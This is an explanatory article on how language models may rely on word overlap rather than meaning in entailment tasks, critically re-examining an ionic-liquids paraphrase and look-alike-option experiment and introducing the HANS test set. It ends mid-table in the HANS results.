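# Surface cues and meaning in language-model entailment: evidence from paraphrased and look-alike wrong options

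## What entailment is, and how wording can stand in for it

One text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, when a typical reader of the premise would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. "The nurse who phoned the doctor left early" entails "The nurse left early". It does not entail "The doctor left early", although every word of that sentence occurs in the premise. The task of recognising textual entailment is also called natural language inference (NLI). Researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, have used it since the 1990s to test whether a program can handle what sentences mean.

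Sentences that follow from a text tend to repeat its words, so a program can often find the right answer by counting shared words, without inferring anything. Language models, which learn to predict words from very large amounts of text, can pick up the same shortcut. A feature of wording or form that predicts the answer in this way is called a surface cue.

### What a typical reader would infer

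The usual definition of entailment dates from the first shared test of the task, which Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini organised for PASCAL, a European research network. In the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), they wrote that a text entails a hypothesis if a person can infer the hypothesis's meaning from the text's meaning, "as would typically be interpreted by people". *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) gives the version that has become standard, in which a text entails a hypothesis if someone who reads and trusts the text would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true.

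The words "most likely" distinguish this relation from logical entailment. For example, one text in the 2005 test reports that a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The organisers acknowledged that he could in theory have been badly wounded and died in 1994, but they marked the pair as true because the context makes that reading so improbable.

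Linguists and logicians use a stricter definition. As Poliak (2020) explains in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, one sentence entails another only if the second is true in every model, meaning every possible state of affairs, in which the first is true. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, divide strict entailment into formal and semantic. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall" because the inference holds whatever adjectives replace "tall" and "thin". "Tom is thin" semantically entails "Tom is not overweight" because the inference holds only by virtue of what the words mean.

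Textual entailment also includes inferences that fail both tests. "Some students managed to pass the exam" suggests that some students failed, and annotators may well accept that as entailed, though the sentence would still be true if everyone had passed. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this reliance on annotators' judgment "entailment by democracy". They object that it gives no basis for correcting the majority, so a model could score well by reproducing common fallacies.

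The majority judgement is fairly stable on clear cases. Two annotators agreed on about 80% of the pairs drafted for the 2005 test. The organisers discarded the rest, then a further 13% or so that looked controversial. Participants who later judged portions of the data matched the official labels 91% to 96% of the time, partly because the hard cases had been removed.

Entailment can hold in one direction only. "The nurse left early" does not entail that the nurse had phoned a doctor. Two texts that entail each other are paraphrases, or close to it. A paraphrase is a rewording meant to keep the meaning, so that the correct answer to any question about the text stays the same. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis allow paraphrases to convey *almost* the same information, which is a problem for any test that relies on rewording.

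### Labels and answer formats

The 2005 test had two answers, true and false. The fourth challenge in the series, in 2008, split the false answers in two, and the large collections of sentence pairs that followed, SNLI in 2015 and MNLI in 2018, made three labels standard:

- **Entailment:** the premise makes the hypothesis most likely true ("The nurse left early").
- **Contradiction:** the premise makes it false ("The nurse stayed late").
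- **Neutral:** the premise leaves it open ("The nurse was tired").

Many experiments merge the contradiction and neutral labels back into "not entailed", because a model that relies on shared words makes the same error on both.

Another format gives the model one text and a list of statements, and asks for every statement that the text supports. *Bridging AI and Carbon Capture* (Sarkar and Saha, 2025) uses this format to test models on chemical engineering. The model receives a claim and a list of propositions and must select all that fit, or "none". The paper describes the task as finding the propositions that "entail the claim", but in its worked example the inference runs from the claim to the propositions it states or takes for granted, so the claim is the premise and each proposition is a hypothesis. The list can include look-alike wrong options, which are false statements whose wording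 and structure are close to those of a true one, and a none option, which states that no other option is correct.

### Shared words and shared structure

Lexical overlap is the share of words that two texts have in common. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, measure it from the side of the hypothesis:

overlap = (words of the hypothesis that also occur in the premise) ÷ (all words of the hypothesis)

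For "The nurse left early" this gives 4 ÷ 4 = 1.0. Other researchers use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The same pair then scores 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57, because the premise also contains "who", "phoned" and "doctor". Overlap figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same formula.

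Syntactic similarity is likeness in sentence structure, regardless of what the words mean. "The pilot who ignored the gardener slept late" has the same structure as the sentence about the nurse, but the two share only the words "the" and "who". Several programs in the 2005 challenge measured how well the structures of the two texts matched, as well as counting words. The overlap heuristic is the rule that a hypothesis is entailed if it reuses the premise's words or structure.

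The rule works on ordinary text for at least two reasons. The easiest way to state something that follows from a sentence is to leave out part of it, so the remaining words all come from the original. Also, two news reports that share many words usually describe the same event. The PASCAL organisers drew some of their pairs from such parallel reports, and programs reached up to 87% accuracy on those pairs, while their overall scores mostly lay between 50% and 60%.

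The link between overlap and entailment persists in recent data. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a collection about Southeast Asian cultures, entailed pairs have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.41, against 0.34 for contradictions and 0.30 for neutral pairs, even after filtering to weaken the cue. Contradictions probably overlap more than neutral pairs because denying a statement means talking about the same things. Before the filtering, a rule that assigned the three labels by overlap alone was right on 56.95% of the pairs, compared with a third for random guessing. On the hardest subset it was right on 39.66%.

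How well word overlap predicts entailment depends on who collected the sentence pairs and how. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) acknowledges that the overlap heuristic is natural for entailment, and reports that overlap predicted the label far better in pairs from two new collection methods than in those from the baseline method. Annotators for a 2005 test were told to avoid a high correlation between overlap and entailment, but they overcorrected, and false pairs outnumbered true ones where overlap was very high. A program that used only word overlap still scored 56.8% on that test, where always guessing the same label scores 50%, and few of the more elaborate systems did better.

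### Four kinds of test item

Since overlap and entailment usually go together, a high score on ordinary pairs cannot show which of them a model is tracking. A pair can have high or low overlap, with or without entailment, which gives four kinds of item. Every item in the table uses the premise "The nurse who phoned the doctor left early". The table compares a model that reasons correctly with a word matcher, a program that answers "entailed" whenever the overlap is at least 0.5.

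| | Entailed | Not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| **High overlap** | "The nurse left early": 4 ÷ 4 = 1.0. The word matcher is right. | "The doctor left early": 4 ÷ 4 = 1.0. The word matcher is wrong. |
| **Low overlap** | "A medic departed ahead of time": 0 ÷ 6 = 0. The word matcher is wrong. | "A pilot slept until noon": 0 ÷ 5 = 0. The word matcher is right. |

A reasoner gets all four right. The word matcher gives the same answers as the reasoner on "The nurse left early" and "A pilot slept until noon", so only the doctor and medic items can distinguish the two, however many of the other kinds a test contains. The word matcher's accuracy on any test is the proportion of items where overlap and meaning agree. If they agree on 90 of 100 items, it scores 90%, and a model that scores 90% on the same test may also be only matching words.

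A good test also needs items where word overlap and entailment agree, not just items where they disagree. A program with the reverse rule, "entailed if few words match", would get the doctor and the medic right and the other two wrong. A program that always answers "not entailed" would get every item like the doctor right. In HANS, a well-known test set in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, accuracy on the false pairs is therefore informative only alongside accuracy on the true ones.

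Real models have shown the pattern in the table. Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on entailment pairs and grouped its answers by word overlap. When the premise contained every word of the hypothesis, BERT was right on 99.7% of the entailed pairs and 13.3% of the non-entailed pairs. When the overlap was above zero but below 0.2, it was right on 55.5% of the entailed pairs and 96.7% of the non-entailed pairs.

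### Two demands on a model that goes by meaning

If a model judges by meaning, its answer should stay the same when someone rewords the premise or the hypothesis without changing the meaning, but should change when a small edit makes a true hypothesis false or a false one true.

The word matcher fails on both counts. Rewording "The nurse left early" as "The nurse departed ahead of time" lowers the overlap from 1.0 to 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33, so the program switches to "not entailed" although nothing relevant has changed. Swapping "nurse" and "doctor" in the premise to get "The doctor who phoned the nurse left early" makes the hypothesis "The doctor left early" true, but the overlap stays at 1.0 and the program's answer does not change.

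A model can meet either demand without meeting the other. A program that answers "entailed" to everything gives the same answer after any rewording, as it should, but also after an edit that changes the meaning. A more realistic case is a model that knows synonyms but ignores word order. It would accept "A medic departed ahead of time" but would also wrongly accept "The doctor left early". A model with the opposite gap could work out from the grammar who left, but reject the sentence about the medic because it does not connect "nurse" with "medic". Rewording mostly tests knowledge of words and phrases, while small edits of the kind above test whether the model has worked out who did what.

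How informative a pass is also depends on the choice of rewording or edit. "Early, the nurse left" keeps every word of "The nurse left early", so the word matcher handles it perfectly. Changing the sentence to "The nurse slept until noon" alters the meaning but also lowers the overlap to 0.4, so the word matcher gives the correct new answer from the lower overlap alone. A pass is informative when a rewording lowers the overlap or when an edit that changes the meaning leaves the overlap unchanged.

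Sarkar and Saha argue that a knowledgeable agent "should be invariant to paraphrased options", and that an agent that is not must be relying on linguistic cues. That is a little too strong, because a paraphrase can change what a sentence suggests without changing when it is true. "Some students managed to pass the exam" and "At least some students managed to pass the exam" are true in exactly the same circumstances, but the second no longer suggests that anyone failed. A careful reader could therefore call "Some students failed" entailed by the first sentence but not the second. A model can also be stable and wrong. Paraphrase consistency is the probability that a model is right on both or wrong on both of two wordings, so it counts consistent mistakes the same as consistent successes.

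### Scoring a selection from a list

When a model may select several options, plain accuracy is a poor summary, and researchers use precision and recall. Precision is the share of the selected options that are right. Recall is the share of the right options that the model selected. Take the same premise with six options, and let the word matcher choose:

| Option | Follows from the premise? | Overlap | Selected? |
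|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse left early | yes | 4 ÷ 4 | yes |
| Someone phoned the doctor | yes | 3 ÷ 4 | yes |
| A medic departed ahead of time | yes | 0 ÷ 6 | no |
| The doctor left early | no | 4 ÷ 4 | yes |
| The doctor phoned the nurse | no | 5 ÷ 5 | yes |
| A pilot slept until noon | no | 0 ÷ 5 | no |

The program selects four options, of which two are right, so its precision is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50. Three options are right and it found two of them, so its recall is 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower figure:

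F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.57

The score has two parts, precision and recall. The program lost precision by choosing the look-alike wrong options about the doctor, and it lost recall by missing the reworded true option about the medic.

A weakness of F1 is that a program can beat the word matcher without comparing the texts. If it selects all six options, it has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.0 and an F1 of 0.67. The PASCAL organisers noticed this in 2005, when answering "true" to every pair gave an F1 of 0.67 on their balanced test and no participating system did significantly better. If the list grows to fifteen options and still has three right ones, selecting everything gives an F1 of 0.33, so the same F1 can be poor on a short list and respectable on a long one. When none of the statements follows from the premise, the none option is the only right choice,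 and a model that selects any other option instead scores zero.

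## The ionic-liquids experiment: three models, reworded options and look-alike wrong options

Sarkar and Saha's select-all test uses reworded options in some conditions and look-alike wrong options in others. They ran it on three small models from 2024: Google's Gemma-2-9B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B.

Replacing random wrong options with look-alikes lowered Gemma's score but raised Llama's and Mistral's. Rewording the options mostly raised Gemma's score and always lowered Llama's. In *From Knowledge to Reasoning*, Sarkar and Saha (2025) suggest that Gemma differs because it relies more on similar sentence structure than on meaning. Their results fit this explanation in some conditions but contradict it in others.

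### How they built the test

An ionic liquid is a salt with a low melting point. Some ionic liquids absorb carbon dioxide well, so chemical engineers study them as a way to capture it. An expert in the field wrote paragraphs on the subject and took 74 single-sentence claims from them.

An earlier release of Mistral-7B than the one tested then listed the facts stated or presupposed in each claim. The expert left 48 of the 74 lists unchanged and corrected the rest, which gave 164 propositions, about 2.2 per claim. Many appeared in more than one claim, so a program grouped the equivalent ones. It got only 28% of the groupings right, and the expert fixed the rest, which left 125 distinct true propositions.

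The expert then wrote three false variants of each proposition, at three levels of difficulty. The example in the paper starts from the true proposition "Ionic liquids can be categorized as conventional or task-specific". Each variant keeps that sentence whole and adds a false qualifier:

| Level | Words added to the true proposition | What a reader needs in order to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "only while recharging batteries" | common sense |
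| 2 | "due to specific environmental conditions and chemical habitability" | common sense and some science |
| 3 | "based on molecular weight, isotope atom count and hydrogen bonding capabilities" | considerable knowledge of ionic liquids |

A second annotator, a specialist in computing and linguistics who knew nothing about ionic liquids, judged 60 propositions, of which 15 were true and 15 were false ones from each level. The annotator's F1 for telling true from false was 67%. For the false propositions, F1 was 80% at level 1, 15% at level 2 and 42% at level 3. Level 2 was therefore the hardest for this one annotator, so difficulty may not rise steadily with level.

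Sarkar and Saha produced the rewordings with Llama-3.1-8B, which is also one of the three models under test. They gave it every true proposition and every false variant with the instruction "Paraphrase the following text without changing the meaning of the text".

Finally, they assembled lists of 5, 7, 10 and 15 options for each claim, in 20 conditions that combine original or reworded right options with different kinds of wrong ones. That makes 74 × 4 × 20 = 5,920 items. Lists that include right options have between one and five of them.

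### One list, worked through

The prompt tells the model it is an expert on ionic liquids, gives it a claim and a numbered list, and asks it to mark each entry True or False with a confidence score. The paper's appendix includes a sample with the claim "Higher energy consumption for regeneration of ionic liquids is a cost-intensive process". Regeneration means driving out the captured gas so the liquid can absorb more. In the table below, overlap is measured relative to the option, and the last column gives the reply that Sarkar and Saha print without naming the model that produced it.

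| Option | Kind | Overlap | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Energy consumption for ionic liquids regeneration incurs cost" | right | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 | True |
| "Energy consumption for ionic liquids regeneration incurs cost only during rainy seasons" | look-alike | 6 ÷ 12 = 0.50 | True |
| "Ionic liquid regeneration involves energy consumption only during rainy seasons" | look-alike | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40 | True |
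| "Adding water to conventional ionic liquids can reduce their viscosity" | unrelated | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.20 | False |
| "Imidazolium-based ionic liquids can have alkyl groups attached to the imidazolium ring" | unrelated | 2 ÷ 12 = 0.17 | False |
| "None of the above" | none option | | False |

The reply has a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.50. It marks the three options with the highest word overlap True and the two with the lowest False. A model that judged the options by topic would also give this reply, since the first three are about the cost or energy of regeneration and the other two are not.

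The right option overlaps more with the claim than either look-alike does, because a false qualifier adds words that the claim lacks. A word matcher with a threshold of 0.6 would get every option in this list right without using the meaning of the qualifiers. The look-alikes are therefore a weaker test of word matching than a sentence like "The doctor left early", which overlaps with its premise as completely as the true sentence does.

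Sarkar and Saha do not define the "random" wrong options in the baseline conditions, but the sample helps to identify them. The two statements in it that are unrelated to the claim are true of ionic liquids and look as if they were borrowed from other claims. The random options are probably of the same kind.

The long look-alike lists must also include statements from other claims. Each proposition has one false variant per level, so a claim with two or three propositions has only two or three look-alikes at that level. A list of 15 therefore needs around ten options from elsewhere and may consist mostly of unrelated statements, while a list of 5 may have hardly any.

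### What look-alikes did to the scores

Sarkar and Saha report the median of the F1 scores at the four list lengths for each model and condition. Each cell below gives the medians for levels 1, 2 and 3, in that order, in percent. The random options have no levels.

| Right options | Wrong options | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | random | 49 | 66 | 55 |
| reworded | random | 49.5 | 63 | 57 |
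| original | look-alike | 35 / 32 / 29.5 | 73.5 / 68.5 / 67.5 | 62.5 / 60.5 / 58 |
| reworded | look-alike | 40.5 / 34.5 / 31.5 | 66.5 / 66 / 64 | 62 / 60 / 60 |
| original | look-alike, reworded | 39.5 / 35.5 / 34 | 66 / 64.5 / 63 | 57 / 57.5 / 58.5 |
| reworded | look-alike, reworded | 33.5 / 35.5 / 36.5 | 63.5 / 64.5 / 60.5 | 58 / 59.5 / 58.5 |

When look-alike wrong options replace random ones, Gemma's score falls from 49 to 35, 32 and 29.5. These losses of 14 to 19.5 points are the largest changes in the table. The same substitution raises Llama's score by 7.5, 2.5 and 1.5 points and Mistral's by 7.5, 5.5 and 3.

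A program that marked every statement True would have a median F1 of about 42 if each list contained all of a claim's propositions, and about 22 if each contained only one. Gemma's scores on look-alike lists lie between those figures, so they may be no better than this program's. Llama's and Mistral's scores are well above both figures.

Longer lists lowered the precision of all three models, as one would expect with more wrong options to choose from. Recall stayed roughly constant for Llama and Mistral but fell for Gemma. Adding wrong options made Gemma reject right options that it had accepted on shorter lists.

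### What rewording did to the scores

The next table gives the change in median F1 at levels 1, 2 and 3 after each kind of rewording, relative to the look-alike lists in their original wording.

| What Sarkar and Saha reworded | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| right options only | +5.5 / +2.5 / +2 | −7 / −2.5 / −3.5 | −0.5 / −0.5 / +2 |
| wrong options only | +4.5 / +3.5 / +4.5 | −7.5 / −4 / −4.5 | −5.5 / −3 / +0.5 |
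| both | −1.5 / +3.5 / +7 | −10 / −4 / −7 | −4.5 / −1 / +0.5 |

Llama's score falls in all nine comparisons. Gemma's rises in eight of the nine, and Mistral's mostly changes by a few points or less. If the paraphrases kept the meaning, the score of a model that judged only by meaning would not change, apart from chance.

With random wrong options, rewording the right ones changes Gemma's score by +0.5, Mistral's by +2 and Llama's by −3. Sarkar and Saha take these differences as a sign that the models rely on linguistic cues. Changes this small are weak evidence of that, and Gemma's is close to zero.

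### Lists with no right option

In six conditions, Sarkar and Saha removed all the correct options, so "None of the above" was the only correct choice. Each cell again gives the median F1 for levels 1, 2 and 3.

| Wrong options | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| original wording | 9 / 2 / 3 | 30 / 29 / 21.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 0 |
| reworded | 3 / 0 / 1 | 17.5 / 17.5 / 18.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Gemma and Mistral almost never get credit for the "None of the above" option. Llama does better, but its results on reworded options are slightly below the score of about 19 that a model would get on these lists by marking every entry True, including "None of the above".

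Sarkar and Saha conclude that the models know facts about ionic liquids but cannot reliably reason with them. The answer format allows a less damaging explanation. "None of the above" is an entry in the numbered list, and the instruction is to say whether each entry *entails the claim*. A model could correctly mark every false statement False and then mark "None of the above" False as well, because that phrase entails nothing. Its F1 would be zero, the same as for a model that accepted all the false statements.

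Sarkar and Saha's cleanup of the replies adds a further uncertainty. They had Llama-3.1-8B repair malformed replies, with instructions to fill in any missing entry as False. If a model left out the last entry, the repair would record a False for the none option. In the sample repair they print, the malformed reply has no entry 1 or 6 and two entries numbered 5, one False and one True. Llama adds a False for entry 1 and turns the True into entry 6, in effect guessing what the model meant. Sarkar and Saha do not say how many replies needed repair.

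They acknowledge that the position of the "none" option may have affected the scores, and they leave this problem for later work. Other researchers have since tested "none" options in more controlled ways.

### Does Gemma go by similarity?

Sarkar and Saha hypothesize that Gemma relies more on syntactic similarity than on meaning, and so goes wrong when a false option resembles the claim. A simple test is to compare Gemma with the word matcher. Each look-alike option repeats most or all of a true sentence, so it resembles that sentence in both structure and wording.

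| Change | A word matcher should | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look-alikes replace random options | fall | falls | rises | rises |
| right options reworded | fall | rises | falls | almost unchanged |
| wrong options reworded | rise | rises | falls | mostly falls |

Look-alikes share words with the claim, unlike random options. Rewording removes some of those shared words, so the matcher should do worse on right options and better on look-alikes.

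No model in the study behaves like a word matcher throughout. Gemma matches two of the three predictions for a matcher but fails the one about the right options, where it gains 5.5, 2.5 and 2 points instead of losing points. Llama, which Sarkar and Saha regard as the better reasoner, loses points there, as a matcher would, but it also loses points when only the wrong options change.

Three other results also count against simple matching in Gemma:

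- **The baseline is too low.** Random options share little with the claim, so a matcher should find them easy to reject, and Gemma's 49 is the lowest baseline of the three.
- **Recall falls on longer lists.** A program that compares each option with the claim separately has no reason to change its verdict on a right option when more wrong ones appear.
- **Harder qualifiers lower the score.** From level 1 to level 3 Gemma loses 5.5 points, close to Llama's 6 and Mistral's 4.5. In the paper's example, the qualifiers get longer with each level, which dilutes the overlap and should make the look-alikes easier for a matcher to reject. Gemma seems to respond to how plausible a qualifier is, about as much as the others do.

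A modified version of the hypothesis, in which Gemma ticks only the two or three options that seem closest to the claim, explains the falling recall. Look-alikes would take places that would have gone to right options, so recall would fall along with precision. But this version still predicts a loss when the right options are reworded, because they should drop in the ranking.

Another possibility is that Gemma struggles when the options resemble *one another*. Rewording only the right options, or only the wrong ones, makes a true sentence and its false variants easier to tell apart, while rewording both would keep them alike. The level 1 results fit this explanation, with changes of +5.5, +4.5 and −1.5 respectively. The level 3 results do not, because rewording both gives Gemma its largest gain, 7 points. Sarkar and Saha suggest something similar but have not tested it. They propose that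 Llama transforms true and false sentences in parallel and Gemma uses the similarity that remains.

The written account of the results sometimes differs from the table, and always in a direction that makes the three models look more sharply distinct or the pattern more regular:

| What Sarkar and Saha write | What their table has |
|---|---|
| Harder look-alikes lower Llama and Mistral, and have the opposite effect on Gemma. | Gemma falls as well, from 35 to 32 to 29.5. It also falls when the right options are reworded. |
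| Rewording the right options lowers Llama and Mistral at every level. | Mistral changes by −0.5, −0.5 and +2. |
| With the right options already reworded, rewording the wrong ones helps Gemma except in experiment 15. | Experiment 15 is not part of that comparison. The exception is experiment 18, where Gemma loses 7 points. |
| With the wrong options already reworded, rewording the right ones lowers Llama at every level. | At level 2 Llama stays at 64.5. |
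| Gemma's scores vary most with list length, then Mistral's, then Llama's. | With reworded wrong options, Gemma's scores vary less than Mistral's in five of six conditions. |

The discrepancy over harder look-alikes matters most. Gemma, like the other two models, got worse as the false statements became more technical. An improvement would have suggested that its answers did not depend on what the statements meant.

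### What else changed along with the look-alikes

If the random options are true statements from other claims, replacing them with look-alikes changes the truth of the wrong options as well as their wording. A wrong option on a random list is then true but does not follow from the claim, whereas a look-alike is false. A model that ignored the claim and marked whatever it believed to be true would accept many of the random options and reject most of the look-alikes, so it would score higher on look-alike lists. Llama and Mistral do score higher on these lists, and their advantage shrinks from level 1 to level 3, as the falsehoods become harder to recognise.

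The models could therefore be making different errors, with Llama and Mistral judging whether a statement is true and Gemma judging whether it is related to the claim. Sarkar and Saha instead suggest that random options are harder for Llama and Mistral because they leave less room for common sense. Both explanations predict the same scores. Including true and false statements among both the related and the unrelated options would distinguish the two explanations.

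The instruction may also have misled a careful model. It asks whether each statement entails the claim, but the right options are meant to be inferred from the claim. Suppose a claim says only that ionic liquids can be conventional or task-specific, and the level 2 look-alike repeats this and adds a false reason. The look-alike entails the claim, because the claim would have to be true if the look-alike were. A model that followed the instruction exactly would therefore mark the look-alike True and lose precision.

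Under the same literal reading, some options marked as right are not entailed. "Ionic liquids are low-melting, non-volatile salts" does not entail the longer option, which adds that they are therefore green solvents. A model that read literally would reject that option, lowering its recall, and would correctly reject the random options. It would have high precision on random lists, lower precision on look-alike lists and poor recall on both, much like Gemma, even though it was following instructions well.

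The false propositions are also longer, averaging 17 words to the true ones' 12. In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much option length affects models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o lengthen options without adding anything that would help answer the question. Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 65.5% on the original exam, scored 53.6% when one wrong option was longer and 85.6% when the right option was longer. When all the wrong options were longer, it scored 64.8%, almost as well as on the original, possibly because the one short option then stood out as the answer.

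Length could therefore raise or lower scores on Sarkar and Saha's lists. On a short list where most of the wrong options are look-alikes, their extra length would mark them as wrong. On a long list with many short, unrelated statements, the few look-alikes would stand out, and a model could tick them for that reason. Llama's score rises when look-alikes replace random options, so a preference for long options cannot be the main influence on it. Such a preference could still explain part of Gemma's fall, since Zhao and colleagues did not test Gemma.

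The number of options a model ticks also affects F1, whatever the reasoning behind each tick. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 questions that each had at least two right answers, and nearly all the models ticked too few options. Llama 3 8B ticked an average of 1.59 too few per question, and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model 1.35 too few. As a result, their recall was 47% and 53%, although their precision was about 80%. Other small models averaged between 0.87 and 2.37 too few.

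When Xu and colleagues told three larger models how many answers were right, the share of questions they got exactly right rose from 33% to 54%. The models could evidently identify correct answers better than their original selections showed. Gemma was not in that study, but if it tends to select fewer options than Llama does, that tendency explains part of the gap between them in Sarkar and Saha's results. But a constant tendency would lower Gemma's scores in every condition, so it cannot alone explain the drop of 14 points or more on look-alikes.

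### What else rewording could have changed

Sarkar and Saha never measured overlap or syntactic similarity between the options and the claims, before or after rewording. The argument that Gemma should do worse when the right options are reworded assumes that paraphrasing makes them less similar to the claim, which is likely on average but not guaranteed. Sarkar and Saha standardised the propositions across all 74 claims, so an option's wording may come from a different claim, and Llama's paraphrase could make it more similar to the claim it is paired with. They published the dataset with their workshop paper in July 2025, so anyone could calculate each option's overlap with its claim and check whether it predicts which options Gemma selects.

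They also report no check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, though they had experts check the propositions, the grouping and the false variants. A look-alike option may be false because of a single word. If Llama reworded "only while recharging batteries" as "when recharging batteries", the statement would no longer be plainly false, and a model that accepted it would lose a point unfairly.

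Errors of this kind would hurt a strong model most, because a model loses nothing on an item it already got wrong. They could therefore explain why Llama, which has the highest scores, drops in every comparison, but not why Gemma gains.

Paraphrases can be checked even in large sets. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also uses machine paraphrases, but includes a step to confirm that each keeps the original meaning and intended answer. Zhao and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4o's lengthened items by hand and found one that changed the question's meaning. Llama-3.1-8B is a much weaker model, and its error rate on technical sentences could well be higher.

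Llama both wrote the paraphrases and was one of the models tested, so it might have favoured its own text. If it did, it would accept reworded options more readily, lowering its score when the wrong options were reworded and raising it when the right options were reworded. Its score fell in the first case but did not rise in the second, so favouritism can explain at most one of the two results.

The wider evidence also suggests that such an effect would be small. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews studies of models that judge text quality and describes their preference for their own output as real but small, variable and mostly a matter of style. In one of those studies, 20 models compared pairs of texts of equal quality; eight favoured their own text and nine disfavoured it. Judging quality is a different task from judging entailment, so this evidence is only indirect.

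A cleaner design has each model answer items that a different model reworded. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) does this with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 600 school science questions from the ARC dataset. Mistral fell from 84% to 74% on the easier questions and from 75% to 69% on the harder ones, and Qwen fell by 6 or 7 points on each. Rewording can thus lower a model's accuracy without any self-preference, and Llama's losses of 2.5 to 10 points are similar in size. In Sarkar and Saha's test, only Gemma had no part in writing the options, since an earlier Mistral model drafted the true propositions.

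The medians are also coarse, because each summarises four list lengths and scores vary widely between lengths. For Gemma on level 1 look-alikes, the standard deviation is 26.6 points, so its scores at the best and worst list lengths differ by at least 46 points. If F1 falls steadily as lists grow, the median is the average of the scores at 7 and 10 options, and the scores at 5 and 15 don't affect it. Rewording could have helped Gemma on some list lengths and hurt it on others without the medians showing it.

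Much of that spread comes from list length itself, so it doesn't measure chance variation. Sarkar and Saha don't estimate chance variation. As a rough estimate, with about 164 right options, a recall near one half has a standard error of about 4 points at a given list length. Most of the changes from rewording are no larger than that.

The results are more convincing because every condition uses the same claims and the signs are consistent, with Llama doing worse in all nine comparisons. However, the nine comparisons are not independent, because the same reworded right options appear at all three levels. Gemma's loss on look-alikes is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its gains from rewording the right options are the main evidence against the similarity hypothesis, but they are small and might not recur with different paraphrases.

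## Test sets in which overlap and meaning disagree

Sarkar and Saha's look-alike options can share fewer words with the claim than the right options do, so a program could reject some of them by counting shared words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) prevent this with HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, whether or not the hypothesis follows. A program that relies on word overlap therefore labels every pair "entailed" and is right exactly half the time.

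### The three heuristics

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on ordinary entailment data follow one or more of three versions of the overlap heuristic, which differ in how much of the premise's order and structure the hypothesis has to keep.

| Heuristic | What it treats as entailed | Rule gives the right answer | Rule gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made from the premise's words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" → "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
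| Subsequence | any unbroken run of words from the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit of the premise | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" → "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" |

In the senator example, the words "the lawyer danced" are adjacent but do not form a unit, because the senator danced, not the lawyer. In the last example, "the actor slept" is a complete clause, but the word "if" means that the premise does not assert it.

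These rules are usually right on ordinary data. In MNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs where the lexical overlap rule gives the correct label and 261 where it does not. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model could learn an exception for negation and keep the rule for everything else.

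### Building pairs from templates

McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates, ten for each heuristic. For each heuristic, the hypothesis follows from the premise in five templates and does not in the other five. One template for the subsequence heuristic is "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]", with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each template supplies 1,000 pairs, so the set has 30,000.

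The templates allowed several controls:

- **Plausibility:** Every noun makes sense as the subject or object of the verbs around it. The set has no pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", which a model could reject because books do not read.
- **Familiar grammar:** Some items depend on a verb that can take a whole clause, as in "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer". McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each relevant pattern.
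- **No double counting:** Items for the lexical overlap heuristic are never subsequences of the premise, and items for the subsequence heuristic are never constituents.

HANS has two labels, entailed and not entailed, because contradiction and neutral were often hard to tell apart. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" suggests that the actor did not help the judge, but doesn't rule it out. McCoy and colleagues counted a model's answer of "contradiction" or "neutral" as "not entailed".

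### How models and people scored

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS without further training. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, SPINN uses a grammatical analysis of the sentence, and BERT was pretrained on a large amount of text before it was trained on MNLI. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the HANS figures in the order lexical overlap, subsequence, constituent.

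| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
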